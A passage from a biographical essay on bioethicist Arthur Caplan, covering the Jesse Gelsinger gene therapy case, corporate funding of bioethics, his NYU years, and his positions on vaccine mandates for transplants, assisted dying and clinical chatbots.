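Penn later added a Department of Medical Ethics, which Caplan chaired from 2002 to 2009, according to NYU's announcement of his appointment. The University of Pennsylvania's *Penn Center for Bioethics* lists more than 20 senior fellows across the university but only five full-time faculty with primary appointments in the department. In 2009 Penn set up a professorship named for Caplan's father, Sidney D. Caplan, with money from the Haas family, and Caplan was its first holder. He told Hiller and Bloom that former junior members of his Penn group now ran the bioethics program at Stanford, and that others had gone on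 to Duke and Louisville.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Kelley had also recruited James Wilson, who directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. Wilson and his colleagues wanted to treat ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. Babies with the complete form usually die. People with a partial form can often control it with drugs and a low-protein diet. The researchers disabled an adenovirus, a kind of virus that causes colds, so that it couldn't multiply, and used it to carry a working copy of the OTC gene into the liver.

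The trial began in 1997. Its purpose was to find a safe dose, and the volunteers could not expect to benefit. The trial had six dose levels, with three or four people planned for each. The highest, 600 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight, was 300 times the lowest.

The researchers first planned to enroll dying newborns, but Caplan advised against it. He argued that babies can't consent and that their parents are too distressed to consent properly for them. Steinbrook writes in *The Gelsinger Case* that there was also a scientific reason to exclude dying newborns, since doctors would struggle to tell harm from the treatment apart from harm from the disease. Wilson later said the decision to use adults drew on advice from Penn's bioethicists, patients' families and outside experts. A federal committee on gene research approved the trial in December 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with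 4 abstentions, although some members disliked the idea of enrolling people who were only mildly ill.

Jesse Gelsinger, from Tucson, was 18 and had a partial form of the disease. It had put him in a coma the previous December, but his doctors considered it generally under control. On September 13, 1999, he became the second person to receive the highest dose. About 18 hours later he was jaundiced and his mental state had changed. His immune system had reacted violently to the virus. His organs failed, and he died on September 17.

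Investigators found that Gelsinger should not have been in the trial that day because his liver was working too poorly to meet the entry standard. Earlier volunteers had shown liver damage serious enough to stop the study under its own rules, and the researchers had not promptly told the FDA. Monkeys given roughly 15 times Gelsinger's dose had developed liver failure, and some had died. In *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (2010), the law professor Robin Fretwell Wilson traces how the approved consent form's mention of dead monkeys disappeared from the version he received.

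James Wilson and his family owned 30 percent of Genovo, a company that gave his institute more than $4 million a year and had the rights to market his discoveries. Penn owned 3.2 percent. The consent form disclosed that they had a financial interest, but not its size. Wilson denied that money had influenced any clinical decision.

### The lawsuit and the advice

Gelsinger's family sued on September 18, 2000, for wrongful death, assault, battery, lack of informed consent and fraud. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Patient's Family Sues Over Gene Study* lists the university, the three main researchers, Genovo, Kelley, two children's hospitals and Caplan as defendants. The complaint alleged that Caplan's advice had led to Jesse's recruitment.

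Henry Miller, a former FDA official, told Salon that Caplan had let the rules of his field override common sense. Miller said a dangerous treatment should go first to people it is unlikely to make worse off, which in this case meant critically ill babies. Alexander Capron, a legal scholar who had sat on the federal committee, replied that most people working on the question had preferred subjects old enough to consent. Robin Fretwell Wilson also calls Caplan's advice the traditional wisdom of its time, though she notes that ethicists have since questioned whether healthy people should face more than minimal risk at all.

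Federal rules favored Caplan's position because they normally allow researchers to expose children to substantial risk only if the research might benefit those children directly. Miller's argument therefore depended on the babies having a real chance of benefit, which a study designed only to find a safe dose could hardly promise. Caplan preferred adults because they could give informed consent, but the weakness in his position was that consent would protect them only to the extent that the researchers informed them properly. Caplan didn't write the consent form, but his advice would have been safer if he had asked to see it.

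Caplan told Salon he had given the advice in "informal, in-the-hall chats" and stood by it. George Annas, a bioethicist at Boston University and a friend, thought the advice was good and agreed that it was casual, but not that it was unimportant. Annas said that someone the *New York Times* quoted every day could hardly claim he hadn't expected the researchers to take him seriously.

No court decided whether an ethicist can be liable for advice of this kind. The two sides announced a settlement for an undisclosed sum on November 3, 2000, and Caplan and Kelley were no longer defendants. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gelsinger Family and University Settle* puts their dismissal before the settlement, while *Gelsingers, UPenn settle suit* (2000) treats it as part of the negotiations. Both accounts may be true. Annas thought there was never a basis for a malpractice claim because Caplan had no relationship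 with the patient.

Caplan is sometimes called the first bioethicist to be sued over his professional role. Salon's description of him as the first prominent bioethicist to be sued is safer, because in 1983 Elizabeth Bouvia, a disabled patient, had sued a hospital ethics committee that wanted her force-fed.

In 2005 the researchers and their institutions settled separate federal charges that they had made false statements about the trial. Penn paid $517,496, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with human subjects until 2010. They admitted no wrongdoing. Caplan was not a party to that case.

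According to Bioethics Today's *On gene therapy and informed consent*, Caplan wrote in a gene therapy journal about ten years after Jesse Gelsinger's death that researchers had changed very little about how they obtained consent. In WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still*, he said he wasn't sure volunteers read the consent forms. He also worried that the extra paperwork had made trials slower and more expensive, and said "we are kidding ourselves" if we think regulation can take all the risk out of research.

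### The house ethicist

Penn's president appointed an outside panel to review the gene therapy institute. Its members included Daniel Callahan, Caplan's former boss at Hastings. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Report of Independent Panel Reviewing the University of Pennsylvania's Institute* (2000) called it "unwise" for bioethicists involved in decisions to report to an investigator or to the institute's director. Many people read this as a reference to Caplan. A month later Penn announced that a new department of bioethics would replace the center. Newspapers connected the two events, and California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* stated that the center had been operating under the institute.

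In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Bioethics-Center Plans Reconfigured by Press*, a furious Caplan replied that he reported only to the dean and the president, that the medical school paid him, and that most of the center's 15 faculty had nothing to do with genetics. He said reviewers had recommended a department before the panel reported, and that the department would exist alongside the center. He called the idea that ethicists shouldn't talk informally to gene therapists "completely stupid."

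He was right about the department, since the center stayed open until 2012, and he probably described the formal reporting lines accurately. But his tenured post was in the department that Wilson chaired, and the panel's report lists him as a member of the institute's executive committee. The relationship could be a problem even if he didn't report to Wilson, because an ethicist who helps run an institute has a stake in its success. Colleagues who can get a quick opinion in the hallway may also feel less need for a formal one.

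Caplan's answer to this general worry was that outsiders don't get heard. He told Salon that it is harder to keep track of genetics from a philosophy department than from a medical school. He had learned the same thing on the rehabilitation ward. This is a good reason for an ethicist to spend time on the wards, but it doesn't follow that he should belong to the department whose experiments he might have to oppose. Caplan later told Hiller and Bloom that he had been the "house ethicist" at Penn, struggling to work out how to respond to a catastrophe in his own institution.

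At NYU he adopted a stricter rule. Caplan (2022) states in *Electronic Long Form (ELF) Disclosure of Arthur Caplan, PhD* that he does not comment on cases or policies involving the university's hospitals or medical school. This keeps him from acting as his employer's defender, but it also means that the hospitals' best-known ethicist does not publicly discuss what they do.

### Company money

Penn's center also took money from the industries it studied. Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the Minnesota center that Caplan used to direct, lists nine corporate supporters in *Pharma buys a conscience*, an article that the campaign group GMWatch reposted. They include Pfizer, AstraZeneca, Monsanto and the gene companies Geron and deCODE. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, drew attention to a code of ethics that Penn's center was drafting for agricultural biotechnology.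 Dow, DuPont and Monsanto paid for the work, and industry officials sat on the drafting committee.

GMWatch's *And now, ethics for sale?* sets out Caplan's defense of corporate funding. He believed that a center could manage conflicts of interest, as newspapers do when they take advertising and stay balanced, and that the real problem was too little corporate money in bioethics. He passed his consulting fees on to the center and couldn't understand colleagues who thought ethicists should work free for rich companies. He said researchers were free to publish what they liked and that an article critical of deCODE was forthcoming.

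Caplan would advise a company privately, but if it wanted to use his name to improve its image, he insisted on being able to speak and publish about what he learned there. He admitted to Salon that this approach had limits. If Celera, a genome company he advised, adopted a questionable policy on patenting genes, he said, "I would be stuck," because people would hold him responsible whatever he had said in private.

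Some evidence supports him. He and Annas had criticized Geron's ethics panel in *Nature Medicine* for issuing its statement only after the company's stem cell research was complete, and Elliott lists Geron among the center's supporters, though the criticism may have come before the company's support. CSPI also found that Penn's center was the only one of 89 bioethics organizations it surveyed with a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest on its website.

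The newspaper comparison is weaker than it looks, because Penn's center had only a handful of sponsors, while a large newspaper has thousands of advertisers. The center's director also both raised money and wrote about bioethics, whereas reporters don't sell advertisements. Even if no company altered a finding, sponsors could influence which questions the center studied, and an article critical of deCODE doesn't rule that out. Annas objected for a different reason. He told Salon that companies know what they are doing and that all they can want from an ethicist is "ethical cover." He advised biotechnology companies himself but wouldn't take payment.

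Elliott (2005), in *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?*, warned that industry money was damaging the field's credibility and that work it funded was appearing in academic journals. Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics [and Other Fables]* replied that no one in the field is free of industry money, since drug companies support the medical schools that employ ethicists, including Elliott's, and the Hastings Center also takes industry contributions. That is a fair objection to anyone who claims to be free of it, but a company has less control over ethicists when it gives to their medical school than when it pays for a particular ethics project, so the difference Elliott cared about remains.

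### New York University

In March 2012 NYU announced that Caplan would lead a new Division of Medical Ethics in its medical school's Department of Population Health, starting July 1. Penn had just merged his center into a department under the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel. A student leader suggested that it might be hard to have "that many big fish in one place," according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Bioethicist Caplan to leave Penn after nearly 20 years*. Caplan said that NYU had pursued him for some time and that he was enthusiastic about Emanuel.

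The division taught medical and public health students, hosted visiting scholars and ran a bioethics program for high schools. *Gene Therapy Research & the Case of Jesse Gelsinger*, from the high school program, is a study guide to the Gelsinger trial. The division's research covered vaccines, transplantation, reproduction, the end of life and the design of clinical trials. The division also housed CompAC. A separate working group deals with gene therapy for children.

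Companies continued to provide some of the funding. Besides Janssen's money for CompAC, Caplan's 2022 disclosure lists a grant for an international fellows program from WCG, a commercial firm that reviews the ethics of research. He also listed paid consulting for several biotechnology companies. In its advertisement for a new director, *Division Director of Medical Ethics*, NYU Langone Health asked for a record of winning outside funding, "including NIH, corporate and/or foundation funding."

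Caplan stepped down as director on December 1, 2025, after 13 years. Four days later, the Medical Futility Blog posted a notice with praise for his leadership and an appeal for donations to support the team he had built. His successor is Brendan Parent, a lawyer who runs the group's research on transplant ethics and edited a book with Caplan on the ethics of sport. NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Faculty & Staff* gives Parent's title as section director. The job had been advertised as one for a tenured professor who would run a division and report to the head of the department. By April 2026, NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics* described the unit as a section within the Division of Healthcare Delivery Science, one level below the division Caplan had founded.

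## Public commentary, books and honors

While he ran these centers, Caplan spent decades explaining bioethics to the public. He told Hiller and Bloom that this was "deliberate, not an accident." Patients and politicians don't read medical journals, but they follow the news. He had learned from required request that a proposal needs politicians' attention to become law, and he decided to get it through the press.

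In the early 1980s science reporters seldom wrote about ethics. Caplan guest-lectured to a science class at Columbia's journalism school, and he phoned reporters to tell them their stories had left out what a treatment cost or who would get it. Two operations helped him interest reporters in ethics. In 1982 surgeons in Utah gave a retired dentist, Barney Clark, a permanent artificial heart, and in 1984 surgeons at Loma Linda University in California put a baboon's heart into a newborn girl. Clark lived for 112 days afterward and the baby for about three weeks. Reporters wanted to know whether the operations should have happened, and by Caplan's account nobody else at the Hastings Center wanted to take their calls.

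### From a newspaper column to Medscape

Caplan began writing a newspaper column at Minnesota. Fox describes a weekly column, "A Question of Ethics," that he wrote for the *St. Paul Pioneer Press* from 1993 to 1996 and that King Features distributed to 25 papers. Caplan told Hiller and Bloom that his column ran in "like 150 papers" and that he started it when he moved to Minnesota in 1987. These may be different columns, since his 1991 piece on the Tuskegee study appeared in a Spokane, Washington, newspaper two years before the column Fox describes began. Fox's figure is safer for the years she covers, because she names the syndicate and wrote only three years after the column ended.

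At Penn he began reaching the public online. His center's website drew up to 300,000 visitors in its busiest weeks, according to Fox, and he wrote a regular column for MSNBC.com, according to ReachMD. He later wrote opinion pieces for NBC News and recorded commentaries for Medscape, a news site for doctors whose editorial board he had joined in 1999. NYU's faculty page also lists radio stations in New York and Los Angeles and a satellite channel for doctors among his outlets. He also appeared weekly on public radio in Boston.

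In *Ask Your Doctor. What Doctor?*, an essay published on December 4, 2026, in the Hastings Center's online Bioethics Forum, Caplan argues that the United States should ban drug advertising aimed at the public. Defenders point out that the ads tell viewers to ask their doctor, who can correct any misunderstanding. Caplan replies that nearly a third of Americans have no doctor and that the average wait to see a specialist is 31 days. This is a good objection to relying on the advice, but he goes beyond his figures when he writes that "many if not most" Americans have no doctor to talk to.

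### The books

Caplan's books for general readers draw heavily on his essays and columns. *If I Were a Rich Man Could I Buy a Pancreas?* (1992) is the most scholarly of them. Its title essay is about how money affects access to transplants. Buying a pancreas is illegal, and the waiting list doesn't rank patients by wealth, but transplant programs check that patients can pay before adding them to the list. Caplan thought this unfair, especially since hospitals ask both rich and poor families to donate.

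In another essay in the book, on whether aging is a disease, Caplan argued that doctors may treat aging like any other harmful change in the body. He rejected the usual view that aging is natural and so medicine has no business curing it. Natural selection acts only weakly on harms that appear after an animal has reproduced, he argued, so aging is probably a by-product of evolution and serves no purpose. He still held a similar view in 2025, when he and two coauthors wrote in the *Hastings Center Report* in defense of efforts to lengthen human life. He is also the lead ethics adviser to the Hevolution Foundation, which funds research on aging.

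In *Am I My Brother's Keeper?* (1998), Caplan turned to patients' trust in the people who treat them, which he thought was failing. Bioethicists had spent thirty years defending patients' right to decide for themselves, but patients also need that trust. Fox reports a related complaint from the same period, that bioethicists repeated a few principles such as autonomy and justice "mantra-like" and treated the individual and the community as opposites.

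*Smart Mice, Not-So-Smart People* (2007) is a collection of short pieces for readers new to the field. The title alludes to mice that scientists had genetically altered to learn faster. Caplan saw nothing wrong in principle with improving human brains too, a view he had defended in *Scientific American* in 2003. He answered the objection that this is unnatural by pointing out that eyeglasses are unnatural too. If only the rich could afford it, he argued, governments should help everyone else get it, as they do with schooling. The second answer is weaker, because his essay on the pancreas describes a country that had not given everyone else that help with transplants.

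*Vaccination Ethics and Policy* (2017), which Caplan edited with Jason Schwartz, is a reader for specialists and students. It covers mandates and exemptions, vaccine safety, research and the distribution of scarce doses. Much of the ethical conflict over mandates comes from how many people must be immune to stop an outbreak. If one infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak dies out once the immune share exceeds 1 − 1/R. For measles, R is usually put at 12 to 18, so 92 to 94 percent of people must be immune. A few parents who refuse can therefore endanger other people's children, including those too young or too ill for the vaccine.

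### May doctors turn away the unvaccinated?

In October 2021 Caplan published a Medscape commentary titled "It's Okay for Docs to Refuse to Treat Unvaccinated Patients." According to MDedge's *Managing Your Practice*, he meant people who could get vaccinated and chose not to. But the American Medical Association's guidance, *Can physicians decline unvaccinated patients*, advises that doctors generally should not refuse someone only for being unvaccinated, because a commitment to care for the sick includes accepting some risk, though the strength of this duty can vary.

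The main reason for refusing such patients is the danger to staff and to others in the waiting room. That reason was stronger in October 2021 than three months later, when the Omicron variant was also infecting many vaccinated people. A doctor could also reduce the danger with masks or see the patient by video.

Caplan's case for requiring vaccination before a transplant depends mainly on the patient's own chances. In January 2022 Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston took D.J. Ferguson, a 31-year-old father who was close to death, off its heart transplant list because he refused the COVID-19 vaccine. Caplan and J. Russell Teagarden defended the hospital in an NBC News article, which KFF Health News' *Different Takes* (2022) excerpted. Transplant patients take drugs that weaken the immune system so that it won't attack the new organ. These drugs make COVID-19 more dangerous and vaccines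 less effective, so the best time to vaccinate is before the operation. "That ups your odds," Caplan said on Boston radio, according to GBH's *Medical ethicist says removing unvaccinated patient from heart transplant list was sound* (2022).

Organs are also scarce. In 2020 more than 91,000 Americans needed a kidney and fewer than 23,000 received one, The Hospitalist reported. If a recipient dies of an infection that a vaccine might have prevented, the organ is also lost to the next person on the list. This argument doesn't depend on blaming or penalizing the unvaccinated. Caplan told The Hospitalist that the issue wasn't "about punishing" anyone, but he had made that harder to believe earlier that month, when he said on CNN that he would "condemn" and "shame" the unvaccinated and suggested charging them more for hospital care.

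The pediatrician and ethicist Lainie Friedman Ross answered him in a medical journal. Ross, in *COVID-19 Vaccine Refusal and Organ Transplantation* (2022), replied to four arguments for excluding people who refuse the vaccine:

- **They are to blame for their risk.** Ross thinks blame is irrelevant, since doctors must act in each patient's medical interest.
- **They won't follow instructions after surgery.** Refusing one vaccine doesn't prove this, and most programs only recommend other vaccines.
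- **They will waste organs.** Most unvaccinated recipients who caught COVID-19 recovered, and patients can lower their risk by wearing masks and avoiding crowds.
- **They endanger staff and other patients.** The risk is real but smaller if the staff are vaccinated, and in September 2021 only 73 percent of health care workers were.

Caplan could accept Ross's first reply without giving up his position. Her second has some support from a heart recipient who phoned the Boston radio program and recalled the many other shots his doctors had wanted him to have. He questioned why anyone would accept all of those and refuse this one, but a patient who accepts the others does not generally ignore medical advice.

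Ross and Caplan mainly disagree about wasted organs. Ross agrees that vaccination affects a patient's chances, but she would list anyone whose expected survival is above the program's minimum. Suppose the minimum is an 80 percent chance of surviving a year, and a candidate has an 85 percent chance without the vaccine and 90 percent with it. Ross would strongly recommend the vaccine but list the candidate either way. Caplan would require it, because the patient could gain the extra five percentage points with almost no burden and someone else could have had the organ.

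Ross points out that programs also accept older candidates, who are riskier too. One could reply that nobody can choose to be younger, but that makes the patient's choice matter, and Ross had argued that it shouldn't. Programs could avoid some of the difficulty by listing unvaccinated candidates and counting the added risk when they rank them. This would be less severe than the absolute exclusion Ross opposes, though it might have done little for Ferguson.

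Ross's main moral objection is about equity. Black and Hispanic Americans had been more hesitant about the vaccine and were already at a disadvantage in getting transplants. By early 2022 the gap had largely closed for first vaccinations but not for boosters. A later single-center study, summarized in NEJM Journal Watch, compared 186 kidney candidates who had lost their active place on the list under a vaccine rule with 744 similar candidates who had not. Asian candidates had 61 percent lower odds of losing their place than white candidates. Such a rule can affect groups differently, although this is not the difference Ross feared. In *Vaccine Mandates for Transplant Patients*, Ladin, Flescher and Reese (2022) shared her concern about inequity but still concluded that mandates are ethical.

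Ross also asked how far the requirements would extend. An ethics service at Loyola University's health system had already recommended requiring vaccination of the patient's home caregiver. Children are the hardest case because they can't be said to have chosen the risk, yet the concern about wasting organs applies equally to them. *Guidance on the Ethical Use of Mandates for Vaccination*, an analysis by a transplant ethics committee, notes that when parents refuse a vaccine, it is the child who suffers from going without an organ.

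Caplan's position on transplants is stronger than his position on ordinary medical care, because a transplant program has to turn some people away and a family doctor usually doesn't.

His more recent writing on vaccines is mostly about the federal government. In 2025 he and two colleagues argued in *EMBO Reports* against testing most vaccines in trials that give some participants a placebo. Such trials leave the placebo group unprotected when a good vaccine already exists. In September 2026 he criticized a speech by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., in *Accomplishing the Unthinkable, RFK Jr. Takes a Bow*. Caplan accepted that Kennedy sincerely wants healthier children, but accused him of breaking a promise to Congress not to upend vaccine policy and of undermining trust in decades of studies that found no link between vaccines and autism. He also blamed Kennedy for the return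 of measles, which is only partly fair because the large Texas outbreak of 2025 began shortly before Kennedy took office.

### Changing his mind on assisted dying

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act took effect in 1997. It lets a doctor prescribe a lethal drug to an adult who is expected to die within six months and has asked repeatedly. A second doctor must confirm the diagnosis, and patients take the drug themselves.

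Caplan was an early critic of assisted-dying laws. He told Hiller and Bloom he had expected people to be coerced into choosing death, and families to press sick relatives not to use up their money. Twenty years later he had looked hard for evidence of this and found none, so he now supported such laws, at least for the terminally ill.

Other research mostly supports him. In 2007 the philosopher Margaret Battin and colleagues compared people who had died under the Oregon law with other Oregonians who had died. The poor, the uninsured, the disabled and the very old were not overrepresented among those who used the law, which suggests that it wasn't being used against vulnerable people. The patients were, if anything, better educated and better off than average.

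But such comparisons can't detect whether impatient children are pressuring a prosperous patient, and the state relies largely on doctors' own reports. Depression is another concern. In a 2008 study, Linda Ganzini and colleagues examined 58 Oregonians who had asked for help to die and found signs of depression in 15. Eighteen of the 58 received a prescription, including three of those who were depressed, and all three died by taking the drug. The law's safeguards failed in those three cases, though not through coercion, and Caplan's explanation doesn't address this. He also said he saw no discontent "at all" with the law, which is too strong because some doctors and disability groups have always opposed it.

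Ezekiel Emanuel, whose department absorbed Caplan's center at Penn, opposes assisted dying, arguing that most patients who ask for it are not in unbearable pain and are more often depressed or afraid of losing control. Oregon's record supports this, since doctors there report loss of autonomy as a reason far more often than pain. Whether that counts against Oregon's law depends on whether losing one's independence is a good enough reason to want to die, which data can't settle. Caplan changed his mind because his own objection had been a prediction, which evidence could refute. The same evidence is of little use for judging laws in countries such as Canada, which since 2021 has allowed assisted dying for some people who are not close to death.

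### Chatbots in the clinic

Caplan has also commented on artificial intelligence. In a Medscape column reposted in January 2026, *Work Clinically and Ethically With Chatbots and AI*, he cited a survey in which 70 percent of the doctors who responded said they used chatbots to help with clinical decisions. He doubted that chatbots were ready for this, saying that they lack access to many of the best medical databases and repeat whatever they find on the internet. He compared using one to a "curbside consult," in which a doctor informally asks a colleague for an opinion. A chatbot may remind the doctor of something overlooked, but the doctor remains responsible and legally liable for the diagnosis. Caplan added that doctors must get the patient's informed consent and keep personal information private. In another column, *Online Diagnosis of Sexually Transmitted Infections?*, he was blunter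 about diagnosis from phone photographs and recommended asking patients about their sex lives instead.

His doubts about accuracy will become outdated first, since they concern what chatbots could read at the time. Responsibility and privacy will matter however good the systems become. The rule about consent is harder to reconcile with his comparison, because doctors don't normally ask a patient's permission before consulting a colleague in the hallway. This may be because the colleague is bound by medical confidentiality and the chatbot's maker may not be. If so, a private system run by the hospital might not need separate consent.

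### Honors and critics

Caplan's main honors include the following:

| Year | Awarding body | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | American Medical Writers Association (McGovern award) | Medical communication |
| 2008 | *Discover* magazine, ten most influential people in science | Making philosophical debates understandable and "democratizing bioethics" |
| 2014 | National Science Board (public service award) | Increasing public understanding of science and engineering |
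| 2016 | National Organization for Rare Disorders (Rare Impact Award) | Work for people with rare diseases |
| 2016 | American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (lifetime achievement award) | Career contribution to the field |

Some accounts date the medical writers' award to 1999. The CV published with Fox's essay gives 1998 and is probably right, since it was written within about a year of the award. NYU's faculty page also lists eight honorary degrees.

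Three of these honors are for explaining bioethics to the public, a practice some of his colleagues disliked. In his memoir Caplan wrote that many of his peers thought "democratizing bioethics through the media was wrong-headed and worse." Cook quotes the passage in *Present at the creation* and mentions the charge that Caplan was dumbing down the field. Cook disagrees with him on many issues but admires his willingness to argue in public. The *New York Times* titled a 2015 profile "Eager to Opine on the Toughest Calls in Medical Ethics." But the disapproval was far from universal. Bioethicists made Caplan president of one of their professional associations from 1993 to 1995, while he was writing his weekly column.

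Caplan told Hiller and Bloom that academics both look down on popular work and envy it. People who said they didn't own a television would then mention hearing him on the radio. He said that someone with a 20-second sound bite can't "build in seven distinctions," and that reporters call him because he is good at it. He answered the complaint that he comments on too much by saying that he seldom comments on anything he hasn't also written about. He advised students to decide what they can credibly discuss and "stick to it."

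He has a long record on transplantation, vaccines and research ethics. The rule is less convincing on other subjects. In 2022 he urged drug companies to stop doing business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and critics objected that this would punish sick civilians for their government's actions. In July 2026 he published *I'm the Man*, an essay on masculinity that moves from the rapper 50 Cent to steroids, cage fighting and eugenics. He makes a reasonable point about health, that men who learn to hide distress may not get help. But he offers little evidence for his claim that toxic masculinity encourages support for eugenics, and a reader who knows him from his work on kidneys might give the claim more weight than it deserves.

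In *Done good*, Caplan (2015) argued that bioethics succeeded mainly because it did good, by using the media to start public debate and change policies. Some critics thought the field had grown by selling its approval to the medical establishment, and others thought bioethicists had fooled doctors into believing in their expertise. Caplan's explanation is hard to test because bioethics also grew for more ordinary reasons. Hospitals needed ethics committees, medical schools had to teach the subject, and from 1990 the Human Genome Project set aside part of its budget for research on ethics.
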